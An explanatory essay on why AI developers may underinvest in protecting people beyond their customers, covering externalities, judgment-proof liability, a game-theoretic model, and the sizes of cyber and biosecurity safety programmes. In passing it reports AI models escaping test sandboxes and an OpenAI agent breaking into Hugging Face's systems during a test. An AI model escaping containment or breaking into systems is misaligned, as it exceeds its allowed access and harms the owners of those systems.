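# Why AI developers may resist investing in making the world safe: profit and other institutional constraints

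## What would it mean for an AI developer to make the world safe?

AI developers are organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The leading developers publish safety policies that deal mainly with their own models, covering which tests a model must pass, which uses are off limits and when to hold back a release. Mengesha observed in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that such policies concentrate on prevention and neglect how different organisations would respond together when prevention fails. A developer can follow its policy fully while hospitals, banks and power companies remain open to attack by someone using a different model.

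Critics say that developers do too little about this wider danger, and some insiders are unhappy too. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026). Coxon objected to the race towards more powerful systems. A related charge is that developers resist spending money and effort to protect people who are neither their customers nor their staff. Resistance here means that people in the company could have done useful work and chose not to, or that the company's own arrangements stopped them. It doesn't include work left undone because nobody there thought of it or because staff doubted that it would do any good.

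Whether it is fair to say that AI developers resist investing in making the world safe depends on what that work includes. Product safety work keeps a developer's own models from harming their users or being misused by them. Broad safety work reduces the dangers of AI to people beyond the company and its customers, including dangers from other developers' models.

### One model, three tasks

A model that can find flaws in software is an example of the difference. In 2023 the best such models could manage apprentice-level cyber tasks, and in 2025 they began to complete tasks that typically require ten or more years of experience, according to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. A flaw is valuable to whoever finds it first, because the software's owner can repair it and an attacker can use it to break in.

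The developer's first task is product safety, which means stopping its own model from attacking anyone. Engineers can train the model to refuse, limit who may use it, and check that it stays inside its sandbox, the sealed environment where they test it. Anthropic reported that its flaw-finding model Claude Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests, according to Kovacs in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026). The company also sorts outside users of its bug-hunting models into three tiers of access, as Todd described in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

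A second task is to help others repair their software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the clearest case. In early April 2026, about 50 partner organisations had access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, and used it to scan their own code. By June they had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities (Davison, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*, 2026).

Flaws still have to be repaired after they are found. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck's November analysis of Anthropic's figures, reports that 217 of 37,966 findings, about 0.6%, were labelled "fixed". The count may miss unrecorded repairs, so 217 is better read as a minimum. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Someone also has to check each report, often the maintainers who look after the software. The maintainers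 of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it. A developer that wants the software repaired therefore has to consider the maintainers' time as well as its model's output.

The third task is to prepare society for rival models that have no safeguards. This work may not involve the developer's own model. A hospital that expects an attack needs backups that the attacker cannot reach and staff who have practised working without their computers. A developer could pay for the backups and training, lend experts, or warn the hospital about what attackers will soon be able to do.

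A useful test for telling broad safety work from product safety is whether the work would still do good if the harmful model came from a competitor. Repairing a hospital's software passes this test because it protects the hospital whichever model an attacker uses, whereas training Claude to refuse an attack helps only if the attacker uses Claude. The distinction is sometimes unclear. When a bank pays to scan its own code with a developer's model, the developer is selling a product, but the scan also makes the bank's depositors safer. Product safety also protects outsiders, since the hospital benefits every time a model refuses to help someone break into its systems.

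### Why safeguards on one model do not protect against another

A safeguard applies only to the model it is used on. It may shape how that model answers, filter its inputs and outputs, or close the accounts of people who misuse it. But an attacker can choose which model to use. If nine out of ten developers have excellent safeguards and the tenth has none, a determined attacker will use the tenth's model if it is good enough for the job.

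*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways that AI models without safeguards become available. Some developers release them on purpose, as the French company Mistral did with some of its models so that users could test and refine moderation themselves. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, small teams can cheaply remove its safeguards. Weights can also leak, as those of Meta's Llama did a week after Meta offered them to researchers on request. Training a model to a given level of performance also gets cheaper over time. The computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing power than was used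 to train GPT-3.

A dangerous ability does not stay with the developer that first achieved it. AISI estimated that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lag the best closed ones by four to eight months. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), Cotra described Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as within a few months of one another. These comparisons are general, so the lag in finding software flaws could be longer or shorter.

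A careful leading developer's safeguards, then, mostly delay attackers. That delay is very useful if defenders use the strongest models to find and repair software flaws before attackers have anything comparable. If nobody repairs the flaws, attackers will eventually find them with their own tools.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues classify what society can do with that time. They use the term adaptation for reducing the expected harm from an AI ability, taking as given that the ability exists and that certain people have it. Climate policy makes a similar distinction between cutting emissions and building flood defences against the effects of warming that happens anyway.

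Their framework traces harm through five steps, with a chance to intervene before each. The table applies it to an attack on a power grid.

| Step | What happens | Possible intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A developer trains a model that finds software flaws | Leave the ability out, or train the model to refuse |
| Diffusion | Attackers gain access to that model or a similar one | Release in stages, check who the users are |
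| Use | Attackers use it against a grid operator | Avoid: detect intruders early, prosecute attackers across borders |
| Initial harm | They get in and cut the supply | Defend: patch flaws first, share warnings among operators |
| Impact | Hospitals and homes lose power, and people may die | Remedy: backup generators, rehearsed restarts, compensation |

Most product safety work intervenes at the first two steps, by changing which abilities exist or who can access them. Adaptation covers the other three steps, which are avoidance, defense and remedy. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly for the person attempting it. Defense makes the attempt fail, and remedy limits the harm after an attack has succeeded.

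Adaptation has worked before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a plain-language essay on the framework by one of the paper's authors, gives the example of cars. Road deaths began to fall from around 1970, even as the number of vehicles grew, thanks to seatbelts, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The comparison is encouraging about whether societies can adapt, but less so about how quickly. Measures against smoking took decades to follow the evidence of harm, as Bernardi and colleagues point out, whereas a lag between AI models may last only months.

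Society's capacity to adapt in this way is called resilience. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) defines it a little more widely, as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. The report also found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI in particular. Developers accused of resisting investment in safety may therefore be exercising ordinary caution when they decline to fund an untested measure.

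The term "resilience" also has critics. Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, note that technology companies use it in promotional material and in arguments against regulation. One objection is that it shifts responsibility to the people affected, who must then adjust to whatever the companies release. They add that a company makes society more vulnerable simply by spreading its products widely, so a fair account of its contribution has to include the harm it does to resilience as well as the help it gives. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, similarly argues that preparation should reinforce efforts to govern AI and never replace them.

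### What broad safety work includes

The most tangible way to make the world safer is to defend it against cyber and biological attacks. A developer could repair software and support the screening of DNA orders, in which companies that make DNA check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. It could also support early detection of outbreaks and stockpiles of medicines. But Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may also use a tool for finding software vulnerabilities, so a developer has to decide who gets it and when.

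Sharing safety research is another way for a developer to make the world safer. When a developer works out why models deceive or cheat and publishes the result, its competitors can use it to make their own models safer. If the developer kept the same research to itself, the work would count only as product safety.

Outside testing is harder to classify because it examines the developer's own model. It becomes broad safety work when outsiders learn something they can act on. Rival companies' models are so close in ability that finding a dangerous ability in one gives outsiders early notice that others will soon have it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that every leading company give a team of independent evaluators the kind of continuing access that employees have, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. The evaluators' work would include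 checking whether the company keeps its safety promises and reporting incidents.

Developers can also help institutions adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its goals a public better able to see through AI propaganda and scams, and institutions that can recover from disruption. Mengesha proposes a registry in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans stating how they would respond to particular events and with what resources, so that they would know one another's intentions before a crisis began. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether society's systems had the maturity to handle the power that AI would bring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026).

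Finally, a developer can slow down when others are not ready. It might release a model in stages, or improve its models more slowly than it could. Amodei calls this "pacing" and wants companies to take the time to make their models safe and let outside evaluators confirm it. Of all the kinds of broad safety work, this one most directly requires the developer to give up revenue, speed or political favour.

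Developers already pay for some of this work, although the known sums are small beside their investment in AI itself.

### Externalities, public goods and the people in charge of safety

In economics, an externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a criminal pays for access to a model and uses it to shut down a hospital, the developer keeps its fee while the hospital and its patients bear the loss. That loss does not appear in the developer's accounts unless a court, an insurer or a regulator makes the developer pay for it. Bengio and colleagues judge that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential cost of the risks they create.

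Externalities can be beneficial too, and some of these are public goods. A public good benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it, so each person is tempted to let someone else pay. For example, if one developer funds a repair to free software, every company that runs the software is safer, including the developer's competitors and their customers. Mengesha sees the same pattern in preparing for AI failures generally: the benefits are spread thinly over many people, while the burden falls on whoever slows down or pays for standby capacity. This reasoning about incentives does not show how any particular developer behaves. It also does not apply to all broad safety work, since a developer can offer a flaw-finding model only to paying customers.

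A company's safety function is the group of people responsible for safety, together with their budget and authority, which vary widely. One safety team may be able to stop a release, while another can only write a memo advising against it. A team may also have ample authority over the company's models but no money for safety work beyond them.

The companies differ in form. Google and Meta are large listed businesses that earn most of their money from advertising. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and since October 2025 its business has been a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. In China, Alibaba is a listed company, while DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

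### Five explanations

If developers do less broad safety work than they could, there are five main candidates for the reason.

- Profit: the work costs the developer money and mostly benefits people who will never pay for it.
- Competition: a developer that spends time or money on the work fears falling behind rivals that do not.
- Internal roles: the people who care about the work lack the authority or budget to do it, and those who have both answer for something else.
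- Purpose: the company's legal duties or stated mission give its leaders little reason, or little room, to protect outsiders.
- Someone else's job: people in the company believe that governments, customers or other organisations should do the work.

Several of these reasons can apply to a single decision. Suppose an employee proposes paying software maintainers to fix the flaws that the company's model has found. The finance department sees no return on the money. The head of research wants the same engineers for the next model, because a rival is about to release one. The safety team likes the idea, but its budget covers only the company's own products, and the lawyers find nothing in the company's mission that requires the spending. Everyone at the meeting may also sincerely think that a government agency should do this. The proposal fails, and it might well have failed even if any one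 of these reasons had been absent.

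## How much do developers already spend on other people's safety?

OpenAI and Anthropic both give money or free use of their models to help protect people outside the company. The headline sums reach $1 billion, but much of that has not been paid out or consists of the developer's own product. The organisations making the promises have also become very rich, so each sum should be compared with the giver's wealth.

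### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has the most to give. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, which is about 0.025% of the combined $167 billion, or 25 cents for every $1,000.

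That percentage is a little unfair to the foundation, which had existed in its present form for only about two months by the end of 2025 and can't spend shares in an unlisted company as easily as cash. Its giving has since grown quickly. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) that the foundation approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to early December 2026. That $1 billion is 0.6% of what the foundation's holdings were worth a year earlier.

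Only part of this money is for safety. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the foundation's safety programme in an essay. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, lists four areas:

- Biological resilience, with priority for measures that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment, indoor air cleaning and early detection of outbreaks.
- Cyber resilience, especially for important organisations that can't afford the defences that large companies buy.
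- Model safety, including independent institutions to evaluate models and research on keeping them under human control.
- Young people, starting with independent research on how AI affects their development.

When the essay came out, some time after April 2026, the foundation was still "working to finalize" more than $130 million in resilience grants. If the $1 billion approved by December includes all of these grants, they make up at least 13% of it. The share may be higher because the foundation expected to add more.

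Other causes have received comparable sums. The foundation announced $100 million for life sciences in April. In September it added more than $125 million for open health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $60 million for weather forecasts for small farmers (OpenAI Foundation, *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026). *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) lists the 163 community non-profits that received a further $50 million. These four sums total at least $335 million, more than twice the resilience grants. In late September the foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as the latest news on resilience.

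Much larger sums may follow. Zaremba expects the foundation to invest more than $1 billion across several programmes within a year, and $25 billion in resilience and curing disease "in the years ahead". The $25 billion is about 15% of the foundation's end-2025 assets. But Zaremba gives no deadline for spending it and doesn't say how it would be split between the two causes, so the foundation could keep its word while spending nearly all of it on medicine.

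### Project Glasswing and Anthropic's accounts

Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* describes the funding of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's main programme for outsiders. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, which let the holder run the model without paying. It also donated $2.5 million to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two projects that support open-source software security, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. The package totals at most $104 million, of which $4 million is cash.

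The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft, none of which needs financial help. But billions of people use the software these companies protect, and Anthropic also scanned thousands of open-source projects itself.

Anthropic's finances are unusually easy to examine because on 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), the prospectus that a company must publish before selling shares to the American public. At the end of June, the company held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter analysis of the filing. Outside banking, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more (Williams, 2026, *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*). In the first half of the year, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion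 more cash than they used (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). In the second quarter alone, it had revenue of $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*).

Glasswing's share of the cash is $4 million out of $131.7 billion, which is 0.003%, or three cents for every $1,000. The whole package, at $104 million, equals 0.08% of that total. The table repeats the calculation with other measures of Anthropic's size.

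| Anthropic in 2026 | Amount | Glasswing donations ($4 million) | Whole package (up to $104 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, end of June | $131.7 billion | 0.003% | 0.08% |
| Revenue, January to June | $16.3 billion | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Cash from operations, January to June | $3.9 billion | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Computing costs, April to June | $5.6 billion | 0.07% | 1.9% |

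Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter. The whole package is worth less than one day of that revenue, and the donations are worth about 45 minutes of it. Tully puts the cash lower, at $122 billion, which would raise the package's share of it only from 0.079% to 0.085%.

But the cash is a poor measure of what Anthropic could give away. Investors supplied nearly all of it, and it covers roughly a sixth of the $800 billion or so that, by Parekh's count, the company has promised to computing suppliers. Tully counts $630 billion in seven contracts and finds that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of that amount. Cash from operations is a fairer measure because the business itself generates it. Compared with that cash, Glasswing is a noticeable expense if the credits count in full, but a trivial one if only the donations count.

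### What a credit is worth

How to count credits matters even more for OpenAI. On 3 September 2026 the company, not its foundation, committed $1 billion to help people who defend essential services. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* describes this as subsidised access to its Daybreak cyber models and products, plus training, technical support and partnerships. Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*, calls it simply $1 billion in AI credits.

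OpenAI isn't listed and hasn't yet published a prospectus like Anthropic's. For scale, $1 billion would be about 6% of the $16.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic reportedly took in during the third quarter of 2026, and a smaller share of a full year's. That makes Daybreak a much bigger promise than Glasswing, even for a very large company. OpenAI made it two months after one of its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) links the announcement to the scrutiny that followed the break-in. OpenAI had reason to want good publicity, but operators of essential services benefit whatever its motive.

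OpenAI's support for defenders had already been moving from grants towards credits. Its Cybersecurity Grant Program began as a $1 million initiative, and in February 2026 the company refocused it on getting its models widely used for defence, with $10 million in credits, according to Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*. In May, OpenAI extended the approach to biology by offering vetted developers and US government partners access to GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model, as its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes.

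A credit can cost the developer less than its face value. Anthropic spent about 48 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. If Glasswing's users cost the same to serve as ordinary customers, $100 million in credits would cost Anthropic about $48 million. The figure would be lower if the computing bill includes training new models, since serving customers doesn't add to that expense. But when computing is scarce, each free request displaces a paid one, so the credit costs its full face value. A developer may also recover the cost later if a water company builds its security around a free model and starts paying when the credits run out.

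How much a recipient benefits depends on what it lacks. A water company with no security staff may gain little from a model but a lot from training, which OpenAI includes. Open-source maintainers already have more reported flaws than they can handle, so they need labour. Dividing the $4 million in donations among the 37,966 findings that VulnCheck counted gives about $105 each, enough for perhaps an hour or two of a skilled engineer's time. The donations weren't meant to cover every repair, and many maintainers work for companies that pay them. Even so, Anthropic has given far more help with finding flaws than with fixing them.

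### A shared fund, and Google

Developers have also pooled some money through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum runs a fund for independent safety research. The founding companies and several charitable donors support the fund, which has paid out two rounds of grants, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from December 2025, puts the AI Safety Fund at "over $10 million" since late 2023. Anthropic took in about that much revenue every two hours in the second quarter of 2026. If the four companies had split the $10 million equally over three years, each would have given about $830,000 a year. Charitable donors also contributed, so the companies' real average was lower.

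The same announcement mentions more than 100 proposals for the latest grants. This suggests that the fund could spend more if it had more money, though the number doesn't measure the proposals' quality. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* limits awards to research on deployed versions of models, which excludes models that a company uses internally before releasing them. Whatever the grantees publish still counts as broad safety work.

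Google's spending is harder to measure. Besides supporting the fund and taking part in Glasswing, it has built Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, and CodeMender, which writes repairs. In August 2021 it promised $10 billion over five years for cybersecurity and $100 million for outside foundations that look after open-source security. Its parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $258 billion that year, so the larger promise came to about 0.8% of revenue annually. That promise is weak evidence of broad safety spending because it mixed Google's own security programmes with help for others. The $100 million is better evidence because it was all meant for outside groups. It is 25 times Glasswing's donations, and Google promised it more than a year before ChatGPT appeared.

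### Why nobody can add it all up

OpenAI's $1 billion for defenders and the $1 billion in grants that its foundation has approved can't simply be added together as spending on other people's safety, because the first sum is partly or mostly a discount on a product and the second includes grants for medicine and farming. The sums also come from different organisations. The foundation's money would not otherwise have been in the company's budget, although nearly all of the foundation's wealth is a stake in the company.

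The cost of most safety work inside a developer is even harder to measure. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it less likely to do something dangerous, but also easier to sell, so an accountant could reasonably book the engineers' salaries under either safety or product development. Security spending is also hard to classify, because protecting a model's weights from thieves protects both the public and a valuable company asset.

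Staff numbers don't solve this problem, because developers don't publish comparable counts of the people who work on safety. Anthropic had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Nolan. If a tenth of them worked on safety and each cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, the total would be $530 million a year, about five times the whole Glasswing package. If the share were 3%, it would be $159 million. Both shares are guesses, and neither separates work on Claude from work that protects people against other models. Figures for computing are no clearer. The best known is the fifth of its computing power that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, which doesn't show how much the team used.

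Developers' accounts also give little detail about the purpose of some donations. Nolan notes that Anthropic excludes non-cash charitable contributions from its adjusted profit. The adjusted profit was $1.6 billion for the first half of 2026, while the company's ordinary operating result was a loss of $693 million. The difference of about $2.3 billion includes staff pay in shares as well as charitable gifts. The gifts could therefore be much larger than Glasswing's donations, and they may have nothing to do with AI safety. Revenue that a developer gives up by delaying or withholding a model doesn't appear in the accounts at all.

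### Is it too little?

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers argued in *Science* that large technology companies should spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on making AI safe and ethical. None of the programmes above comes close to that share. But the proposal also counts spending on the safety of a developer's own products, so a developer could in principle meet it without protecting anyone from a rival's model.

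The writer Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He adds that the company has spent very little of the money it has raised. The prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic will do, since lawyers write such documents to reassure investors and avoid lawsuits, but it does show which plans the company was willing to present to future shareholders.

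Developers and their allies have a reasonable reply. Zaremba writes that AI companies already invest "substantial resources" in model safety and that the rest of the task needs independent institutions, which developers can't create by spending alone. The money is also very new. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, and its operations first generated cash in the first half of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation approved about 24 times as much in eight months of 2026 as it granted in all of 2025. At that pace, judgements based on last year's figures soon go out of date.

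The amount of useful safety work doesn't change with a developer's revenue, so percentages of revenue can't settle whether developers spend enough. Looking for useful work that lacks money is more informative. Candidates include the backlog of unrepaired flaws and the research proposals that the Frontier Model Forum's fund turned down. These companies could probably afford to fund both. Anthropic could double its donations to open-source security with another 45 minutes' revenue. Inability to pay is therefore a poor explanation for gaps of this size, though staff may doubt that more money would help, or maintainers may be unable to hire quickly.

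### The kinds of work that get money

The sums follow a pattern when sorted by what the recipient gets.

| Programme | Amount | What recipients get | Does it also promote the giver's products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | $1 billion committed | Subsidised models, training and support | Yes |
| Glasswing credits | Up to $100 million committed | Use of Anthropic's model | Yes |
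| Glasswing donations | $4 million | Cash for open-source security | Very little |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, from four companies and charities | Research grants | Very little |
| OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme | Over $130 million in preparation | Grants | Mostly no |

The first four rows total about $1.11 billion. Only $14 million, or 1.3%, is clearly cash for outsiders, and charities supplied part of that $14 million. The proportion may be somewhat higher, since Daybreak's training and partnerships could include payments to other organisations. Companies mainly fund defence against cyberattacks, and do so by supplying their own models.

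This is what one would expect if developers favoured safety work that also wins customers. But they may instead be offering a strong model because nobody else can supply one, and a bank under attack may want it more than money. These two motives would lead to different spending where the useful tool isn't a model, as with a hospital's offline backups, a rehearsal for restarting a power grid, or a volunteer's time checking bug reports. Apart from Glasswing's small donations, little of the money the companies have announced is clearly for this kind of work.

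The OpenAI Foundation is the main exception. Protective equipment and cleaner indoor air would help in a pandemic no matter which AI model had helped cause it, and people wouldn't need a ChatGPT subscription to benefit. Recipients of the foundation's community grants can also use any company's AI or none. The foundation's wealth still depends on OpenAI's success, but its staff don't have to justify a grant by the sales it might bring.

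## When does profit discourage safety work?

People who work for a company usually have to justify spending by what the company gets back. Economists expect a profit-seeking company to keep paying for safety as long as each extra dollar saves or earns it at least a dollar. If the profit explanation is right, developers will therefore fund some safety work but stop too early, because they don't count what other people gain from it.

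Suppose safety work comes in pieces that cost $1 billion each. The first piece saves the company $3 billion, and each further piece saves half as much as the one before. The company buys two pieces and stops, since a third would save it only $750 million. If society gains 20 times as much as the company, the third piece is worth $15 billion to society and even the sixth is worth $1.9 billion. The company therefore leaves undone four pieces that are worth their cost to society, even if no one there is careless or malicious.

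Courts can narrow this gap by making companies pay for the harm they cause. If a company always had to pay in full, it would gain as much from preventing harm as society does, and it would buy all six pieces. But a court can't collect more than the company has.

### Harm too large to pay for

A hypothetical AI model with a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion in harm carries an expected loss of $200 billion (the harm multiplied by its probability). A developer worth $1 trillion can lose at most that much, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. Halving the risk would be worth $100 billion to society but only $5 billion to the company. If a safety project could do this for $20 billion, it would be well worth funding for society, but the shareholders would lose money on it.

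A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that such a company has too little reason to take care and too much reason to do risky things. It also has little reason to buy liability insurance, because much of the cover would protect its victims rather than its own assets.

The invented company's value is realistic, since PPC Land puts OpenAI's valuation at over $850 billion. But the result depends on the harm and its probability, which are both made up. If the harm were $500 billion, the same company could pay for all of it, and the problem would disappear. A developer worth $10 billion would gain only $50 million from halving the risk of the $20 trillion disaster. Small developers therefore have the weakest financial reason to prevent a catastrophe.

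The problem is even worse for work that limits the damage. Suppose backup systems for hospitals and power grids would cut the harm from $20 trillion to $10 trillion without making the disaster less likely. Society would again gain $100 billion, but the company would gain nothing, because it would be bankrupt either way. Fear of lawsuits can therefore give a developer some reason to make a catastrophe less likely but none to reduce its harm.

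The people who run and own the company have more to lose than their shares. A $20 trillion disaster would damage any large shareholder's other investments and might kill the executives, which is good reason to doubt that they consider only the company's losses. But each bears a tiny part of the total harm and may receive a much larger part of the profit, so their personal interest is still a poor match for society's.

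### Tsoy's model of everyday accidents

Most accidents with AI cost far less than a large company is worth. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out who would pay to prevent them. In the model, a single provider sells access to its AI to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use it for customer service. If an agency's chatbot gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation and pays any fine, while the provider pays nothing directly.

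The provider and the firms all try to maximise their profits, and they make their decisions in this order:

1. The provider chooses how much safety training to give its model.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm chooses how much safety training to add for its own purposes.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

Tsoy measures safety training by the number of examples used. More examples make accidents rarer, with diminishing returns. A firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/s^β, where s is the effective amount of safety training and a is the cost that would remain with perfect training. The number b sets how much accidents add to the firm's costs, and β sets how quickly training reduces that added cost. The provider's examples help every firm, but they suit each firm's task less well than its own examples.

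Each firm has a target for the total level of safety. It counts what the provider has already done and adds only enough to reach that target. As the provider does more, the firms do less, and once the provider passes their target, they add nothing.

Firms aim for more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A safer travel agency has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. Those customers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry, since they have only moved from one firm to another. In Tsoy's equations, a cut in a firm's costs is worth (2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to the firm as to the industry, where m is the number of firms and γ runs from 0 to 1 as their products become more alike. With five firms and γ at 0.5, the ratio is 2.3. If β is 1, each firm then aims for about 53% more safety training than would be best for the industry's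 profit.

The firms' target isn't necessarily too high for everyone else, since customers also benefit from lower costs. In the five-firm example, it is about 3% below the level that maximises the combined gains of companies and consumers, while with eight firms it is slightly above that level. Adding rivals also reduces each firm's sales, which lowers its target, so more competition doesn't always increase safety.

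The provider profits from safety only through its fees. Firms will pay more for a safer model, but bargaining gives the provider only part of the extra value. The provider has also already paid for training when bargaining starts, so the firms needn't cover that cost. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and has examples that transfer moderately well to the firms' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). While the firms are still adding training of their own, the provider does only about a quarter as much safety work as would maximise the industry's profit. The firms would all be better off if they jointly paid it to do more, but each one negotiates alone.

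As long as the firms make up the difference, the provider's underinvestment makes safety more expensive without making the finished products less safe. Once the provider does all the safety work, it alone determines how much gets done. Competition between the firms then raises the price they will pay for a safer model, which can offset the provider's small share of the gain. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may underinvest.

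Regulation changes these decisions in several ways:

| Intervention | Effect on safety work | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety level for the firms' products | None if it is below the firms' target. Above that, total safety rises | Firms may stop using AI if the rule is too strict |
| Minimum safety level for the provider's model | The provider does more and the firms may do less. The total rises only if the minimum exceeds the firms' target | The provider may leave the market if the rule is too strict |
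| Higher fines for accidents | Total safety rises | Lower profits and possibly slower adoption |
| Subsidy for the firms | Total safety rises if they do safety work of their own | Public cost |
| Subsidy for the provider | Total safety rises if the provider does all the safety work | Public cost, though taxes on the industry could cover part of it |
| Moving existing liability from the firms to the provider | None | The provider raises its fees to match |

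The last result implies that suing developers instead of their business customers doesn't make AI safer if the total liability stays the same. It changes only the price of access. Extra liability does increase safety work if training can prevent the accidents in question. Otherwise, it mainly cuts profits and may reduce safety work.

These results assume that firms are identical, regulators enforce every rule perfectly, AI doesn't drive any firm out of business, and more safety training never makes the model less useful. Tsoy expects that several competing providers would charge lower fees but do the same amount of safety work if firms find it hard to switch between them. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, weak regulation made AI less safe. Tsoy finds no such effect and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and bargaining.

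Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risk, so nobody in the model causes more harm than they can pay for. The main results don't count direct harm to consumers either. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it doesn't always justify more safety work. Safer products cost less to supply, so firms sell more of them, and more use can mean more accidents. The model also omits harm to anyone who isn't a customer. It therefore helps explain why a developer would stop its AI from embarrassing a travel agency that uses it, but can't show whether the developer would protect a hospital that buys nothing from it.

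### The dangerous valley

Some safety work could leave society worse off if it stops partway. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) call this the dangerous valley problem in *Safeguarding the safeguards*. A model is in the valley when it is safe enough for its developer to gain from releasing it, but not safe enough for society to gain.

Suppose that releasing the model would earn the invented company $30 billion and bring society $100 billion in benefits, including that profit. A catastrophe would still cost society $20 trillion and the company $1 trillion.

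| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected result from release | Society's expected result from release | Does the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Loses $20 billion | Loses $900 billion | No |
| 1% | Gains $20 billion | Loses $100 billion | Yes |
| 0.25% | Gains $27.5 billion | Gains $50 billion | Yes |

The company will release the model once the risk falls below 3%, but society benefits only if the risk is below 0.5%. The valley is the range between those figures. Safety work that cuts the risk from 5% to 1% costs society an expected $100 billion, because the company would not have released the model at 5%. If the work continues until the risk is 0.25%, society gains from the release.

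This reasoning assumes the developer knows roughly how risky its model is, but a developer that underestimates the risk could enter the valley by accident. Nobody can yet measure the chance of an AI catastrophe well enough to say whether any real model has been in the valley, so the argument remains theoretical. The danger may also begin before release. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so the decision to run a test can have its own valley.

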